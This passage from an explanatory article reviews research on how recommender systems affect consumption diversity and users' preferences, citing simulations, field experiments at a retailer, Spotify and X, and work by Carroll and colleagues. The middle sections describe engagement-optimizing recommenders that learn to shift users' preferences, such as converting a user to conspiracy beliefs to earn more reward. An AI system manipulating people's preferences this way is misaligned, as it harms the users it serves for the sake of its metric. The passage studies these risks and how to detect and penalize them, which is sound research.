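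We therefore have little reason to attribute the decline over time in this simulation to the recommender. There is stronger evidence that some of the algorithms increase similarity and concentration on Amazon, because both rise with adoption. But every comparison with zero adoption depends on how the simulated users behave without recommendations. If real shoppers explore more than the simulated ones, recommendations narrow people's choices more than they do in the simulation. Consumption can also become more even without users discovering anything new. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm users spread their listening more evenly, but mostly over artists they already knew.

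### Experiments with real customers

Field experiments let researchers observe how people behave without recommendations instead of guessing. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with over 1.1 million users. Most users saw no recommendations. Two smaller groups saw a panel of products, one based on what other customers had viewed and the other on what other customers had bought.

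Both panels increased the concentration of sales, and the one based on purchases had the larger effect. It raised the best-selling subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share from 10% to 14.5%. Less popular products sold more than they did without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained more. The range of products each person bought did not clearly change, though a change would be hard to detect because most buyers bought only one item during the experiment. In the purchase records, more customers bought across different subcategories, but they tended to branch out into the same ones. Lee and Hosanagar think this is why individual exploration does not make sales more varied overall.

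The result on Spotify was almost the reverse. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. One group got personal recommendations based on their music listening, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

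Holtz and colleagues found that personal recommendations increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%. Among people who played at least one, individual diversity across podcast categories was 11.5% lower. Because personalization also brought in new listeners, who may differ from the rest, the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case, and found that their diversity fell too. Differences between listeners, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix, rose by 6%. Listening became less concentrated among the top 1,000 podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

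Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because they used different measures, algorithms and settings. The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient for total consumption moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. The difference between the control groups seems a more likely reason. Customers in the retailer's control group saw no recommendations and searched and browsed in their own ways, while recommendation panels drew the other customers toward what people had already viewed or bought. Spotify's control group saw popular podcasts, which already pushed people of the same age, gender and country toward the same ten shows, so replacing that list with personal recommendations let their listening diverge.

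If this is right, personalized recommendations concentrate consumption more than having no recommendations does, but less than a list of hits does. No single experiment here tests all three conditions, but two other studies fit the pattern. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which personalized recommendations made total sales more diverse than popularity-based ones did. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a model of viewers' choices to compare Netflix's current system with random recommendations, a popularity ranking and the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier. The current system combined high engagement with high diversity of consumption, and moderately popular titles gained most from it. These comparisons come from the model, which the researchers checked against an experiment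 that randomly varied how often viewers saw different categories.

The retailer's experiment and Spotify's provide little evidence about the feedback loop. Spotify did not update its lists during the two weeks, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed a podcast. The retailer retrained its algorithms every three days, but on data from the whole website, where about three quarters of users saw no recommendations. Both experiments show what recommendations do when they are first introduced. The growing similarity that Chaney and colleagues found with repeated training has so far appeared only in simulations.

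### When creators adapt

The supply of items can also change. Lucherini and colleagues extended their simulation with creators who shift their output toward whichever of their items users have just chosen. Each creator's range narrowed under every recommender, and most under those based on popularity and social contacts. It narrowed even under random recommendations, so in this model following the audience is enough to narrow a creator's range. The catalogue as a whole can stay varied if creators specialize in different things. If they drift toward the same thing, the Jaccard index may not reflect it. In an example from Lucherini and colleagues, two users are each loyal to a different creator. As the two creators' work becomes more similar, so does what the users consume, but the index stays at 0 because the users still have no items in common.

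## Recommendations that change what people want

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' choices became more alike even though their preferences never changed. Real users can also acquire or lose tastes. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants, rather than in what the system shows or what the user picks. A user who starts searching for cooking videos on other sites may have had a preference shift, while one who watches them only because they fill the top of the screen has not.

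### Removing the recommender

One test is to remove the recommender and see whether the changed behaviour lasts. In the click model, the click rate for the favoured genre would fall straight back to 70%, because the recommendations changed only what users chose. If the rate settled at 73% instead, part of the change would have lasted without the recommender.

The test needs a comparison group, since tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the platform. Ideally, the platform would assign new users at random to a feed with or without the recommender, later give everyone the same plain feed, and compare the two groups. Switching the recommender off for existing users is easier but less informative, because if nothing changes, either the recommender never had an effect or its effect is permanent.

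Even a lasting difference in behavior may have causes other than a change in taste. A listener who found jazz through recommendations and still plays it a year after the recommendations stop may like jazz more than before, or may play it out of habit. The recommendations may also have introduced the listener to musicians they would always have enjoyed. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models recommendations as information of this kind, which makes users more likely to explore unfamiliar parts of a catalogue. Researchers could test this last explanation by giving the comparison group a plain list of the same musicians, but habit is harder to distinguish from taste.

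### A theory with memory

Because the distribution map has no memory, it cannot represent such lasting effects. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map,

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ),

where dₜ is the distribution of data in round t. It depends on the current model and on the data of the round before. One of their examples is

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ),

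with δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 this is the original framework. At δ = 0.1, it is as if a tenth of the users adjusted to the current model in each round while the rest carried on as before.

If we put the click model into this formula with δ = 0.1, the stable model is still θ = 0.25, with a click rate of 75%. But when the platform removes the recommender, the rate falls only to 74.5% in the first round and to 71.7% after ten. While the recommender runs at its stable point, the logs look the same for every positive δ, so we cannot use them to estimate how long its effects would last.

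Brown and colleagues define stability for the users and the model together. A distribution and a model are a *stable pair* if deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and retraining on the distribution leaves the model unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to such a pair under stricter versions of Perdomo and colleagues' conditions. In their example, which uses squared loss, the outcome in each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the prediction. Because of the term εd, retraining converges only when ε is below 1/2, rather than below 1.

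At ε = 0.6, for instance, predictions that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing without limit. If the platform kept θ fixed, the outcome would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ. So the feedback strength is 0.6 over one round and 1.5 in the long run. A short A/B test would measure a value close to 0.6, which would make retraining look safe.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which gives music platforms as an example, lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that Brown and colleagues also look for the best single model to keep in place. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which maximizes total reward over many steps, has more freedom because it can show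 one kind of content now based on how users will respond to another kind later.

### The case against long horizons

Most recommenders have been myopic, meaning that they maximize engagement at the next step. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training for long-run engagement carries a particular danger, because it favours recommenders whose content moves users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Engagement metrics do not penalize this shift.

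Experiments support the first premise, though the effects go in both directions. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) review the psychology in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. In one experiment, people saw pictures of fictitious products with various proportions, and each additional exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03. In other experiments, enjoyment fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second of a song and the end of its first minute, and by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings of a painting. These experiments were mostly too short to show a lasting change in taste.

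For the second premise, Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms have more content for some preferences than for others, and that people with strong preferences engage more than people with neutral ones. Both claims seem likely, but in their 2022 paper they do not measure how much engagement a real platform could gain by changing its users' preferences.

A theorem supports the third premise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a user with two possible sets of preferences, who switches permanently from the first to the second if the system takes a certain action. The user's preferences at each step determine the reward for that step. If some policy earns more average reward per step after the switch than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

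In one example, a user named Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points of reward the first time it shows them to him and gains 100 each time after that. If it plans two steps ahead, it breaks even by converting him, and if it plans three steps ahead, it gains 100. However, the theorem describes optimal policies, and a real recommender may never learn to change its users when doing so is slow and lowers its reward at first.

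A longer horizon can also remove a bad influence. In another example from the 2024 paper, a myopic system always chooses clickbait because it raises engagement now, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it because it erodes the user's trust in later recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Myopic systems also change users' preferences. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. Tastes and items are vectors of length 1, and their inner product measures liking. If a user likes an item at 0.17 and moves at a rate of 0.1, then 20 recommendations of that item raise the liking to 0.76. In this model, a system can earn high ratings by repeating almost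 anything the user mildly likes. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a learning algorithm that treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. Under certain conditions it still learns users' preferences correctly, but the more it relies on what it already knows instead of trying other items, the more it can polarize users.

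The last premise holds for engagement metrics almost by definition, because a click counts the same whether or not the platform created the wish to click. Long-run engagement does capture changes that drive people away, but not changes that users would have objected to beforehand and that keep them watching afterwards.

### Predicting shifts before deployment

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate these shifts before they deploy a recommender. Their 2022 method starts from logged slates, which are the lists of items a user saw, and the choice the user made from each. It assumes a formula for how preferences turn into choices:

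P(user picks x) ∝ P(x is in the slate) × exp(β x·u).

Here u is the user's preference vector, x·u is the engagement value of item x, and a higher β makes choices less random. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The formula turns this distribution into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the logged choices, so the method doesn't require observing preferences directly.

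The method forecasts the effect of a new recommender by simulating each user's future. It draws a slate from the recommender, samples the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats.

The platform must then decide which preference shifts are worrying. Carroll and colleagues list "safe shifts" and flag whatever departs from them, rather than trying to define bad shifts. One safe shift is no shift at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is the shift that would occur if users received random recommendations. They calculate the value of each item a user picks under the new recommender according to three sets of preferences: those the user has by then, the initial ones, and those that random recommendations would have produced. A large gap between the first value and the other two is a warning sign. Penalized training maximizes the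 sum of all three values, with equal weights.

The test simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. Users drifted toward preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. They chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so engagement was easier to obtain there. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
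|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalized myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalized long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained over a long horizon without a penalty got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the users' choices were worth nothing to them by their original standards. It gathered users in one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less far.

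The penalized long-horizon system was trained on the sum, so its high score on that measure is expected. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but it got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized version. It got only 8% less than the myopic system, and its users' choices stayed much closer to what they originally wanted.

These figures also assume that the platform knows exactly how its users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network instead, it still ranked penalized systems above unpenalized ones, but it overestimated the value of the unpenalized ones. For the long-horizon system in the table, it estimated the value under random-recommendation preferences at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A platform could use such a network to compare two recommenders, but using it to certify one as harmless would be risky.

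The experiment shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about how often recommenders shift people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment to make the incentive visible, and real users may change in more complicated ways. The method also assumes a formula for how people choose. Only the product of β and u affects choices, so if someone's choices become more consistent, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether the person's preferences have grown stronger or the choices less random. Carroll and colleagues reply that inferring hidden preferences is probably impossible without some such assumption, and that earlier simulations had assumed the whole process of preference change. The method's estimates remained fairly accurate when the formula was moderately wrong, and a wrong formula tended to predict choices worse, which a platform could notice.

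### Which shifts deserve a penalty

Random recommendations are not neutral, because they show users the catalogue in its existing proportions. If most of it is celebrity gossip, users will mostly see gossip. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Carroll and colleagues would rather compare against a user who knew the entire catalogue and chose freely from it. No such user exists, so they settle for random recommendations, which at least take the choice away from the recommender.

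The penalty also applies to changes that people welcome. Suppose a listener values jazz at 0.1, discovers it through recommendations and comes to value it at 0.8. Measured against the initial preferences, every jazz track now has a gap of 0.7, the same as for a harmful shift of that size. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation. They regard the list of safe shifts as incomplete, treat a flagged shift as a reason to investigate, and do not want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Dean and Morgenstern do study that goal, and design recommendations that leave a user's preferences approximately unchanged when the catalogue is varied enough.

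The 2024 paper gives reasons to doubt that any baseline is adequate. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when measurement begins, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will push him back toward them if he changes his mind. Serving initial preferences can even change a person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him in a life he hates. Using the preferences he would have developed without the system does not solve this problem, and it rules out any improvement on those preferences.

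Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the user likes it at least as much as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that test. Inaction is also hard to define for a feed, which has to show something in some order. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more careful about influence in such cases.

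### Experiments on ratings and attitudes

Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) studied the ratings that a shopping site displays beside recommended items. According to Lankireddy and colleagues' summary, these ratings affect users' preferences at the time of consumption. This is an anchoring effect, in which people's judgments shift toward a number they have already seen. If the displayed rating is a prediction, this shift makes the prediction look more accurate. But a rating given immediately cannot show whether the change in preference lasts.

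Spotify's podcast experiment also does not establish that recommendations changed what people wanted. Holtz and colleagues write that its results suggest personalized recommendations could affect preferences, but people with fixed tastes would also play a narrower range of podcasts if the home screen offered them a narrower range.

The closest thing to a removal test on a large platform is an experiment on political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. X offered both an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

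Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made attitudes on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect; on the same question, the difference was one point and not statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than the other.

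Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the missing reversal is due to the accounts people follow. A small sample does not explain it, because the switching-off comparison had about three times as many people as the switching-on comparison. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%), and users who left the algorithm did not unfollow such accounts. The chronological feed therefore keeps showing posts from accounts that the algorithm introduced, and the attitudes may last because this exposure continues. To find out whether the attitudes would last without it, researchers would have to reset the follow lists as well. The persistence is also an inference from two groups with different histories, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

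This result changes how we should read an earlier null finding. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this lowered engagement and changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarization. Because that experiment only switched the algorithm off, it cannot distinguish a harmless algorithm from one with effects that last after it is switched off. The X experiment doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had such effects either, since platforms differ in content and aims.

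Effects may also depend on which posts an algorithm moves. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. The reordering did affect how people felt about the opposing party. All of this evidence concerns politics, and a taste for jazz or cooking videos may be easier or harder to change than a view of the war in Ukraine.

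### Familiarity and boredom

People can also tire of what a platform recommends. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes an economic model, published in 2026, in which people need some exposure to a style to enjoy it but tire of it after too much. A simple formula with this shape, not taken from Knight, is enjoyment = 4f(1 − f), where f is familiarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A listener with f = 0.8 for pop and f = 0.1 for jazz enjoys them at 0.64 and 0.36. A platform that considers only immediate enjoyment plays pop, which makes the listener more tired of it. Playing enough jazz to reach f = 0.5 would raise enjoyment of jazz to 1, but each of the first few tracks would score lower than pop in a test.

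Knight separates two errors that a platform can make. The first is to judge experiments over weeks or months when tastes develop over years, which can happen even if the platform understands familiarity perfectly. The second is to mistake the effects of its past recommendations for the fixed quality of the content. The second error can lead to what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, where the platform accurately predicts boredom that its recommendations cause. This equilibrium is the stable point of the click model, with worse consequences for users.

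In Knight's model, a moderate amount of prediction error improves users' welfare because it gives them a break from overplayed styles and exposes them to unfamiliar ones. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a little noise made interests drift faster. The two results are compatible, since Knight counts a new taste as a gain if people enjoy it. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, notes that Knight's model uses no subscriber data and that platforms could add variety deliberately instead of relying on errors. The model does make the testable prediction that recommenders that maximize short-term engagement should bore people faster than human editors do.

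### Asking users what they want

Platforms have begun to use what people say they want alongside what they click. In October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) explains that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok's topic controls show less of a subject without eliminating it. If someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches the next one that appears, the view may count against the request. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause on a subject should last for its stated duration, whatever the user watches.

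Such a rule would protect a stated wish from the feedback loop from then on, but it would not undo earlier influence on the wish. If recommendations have already led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.
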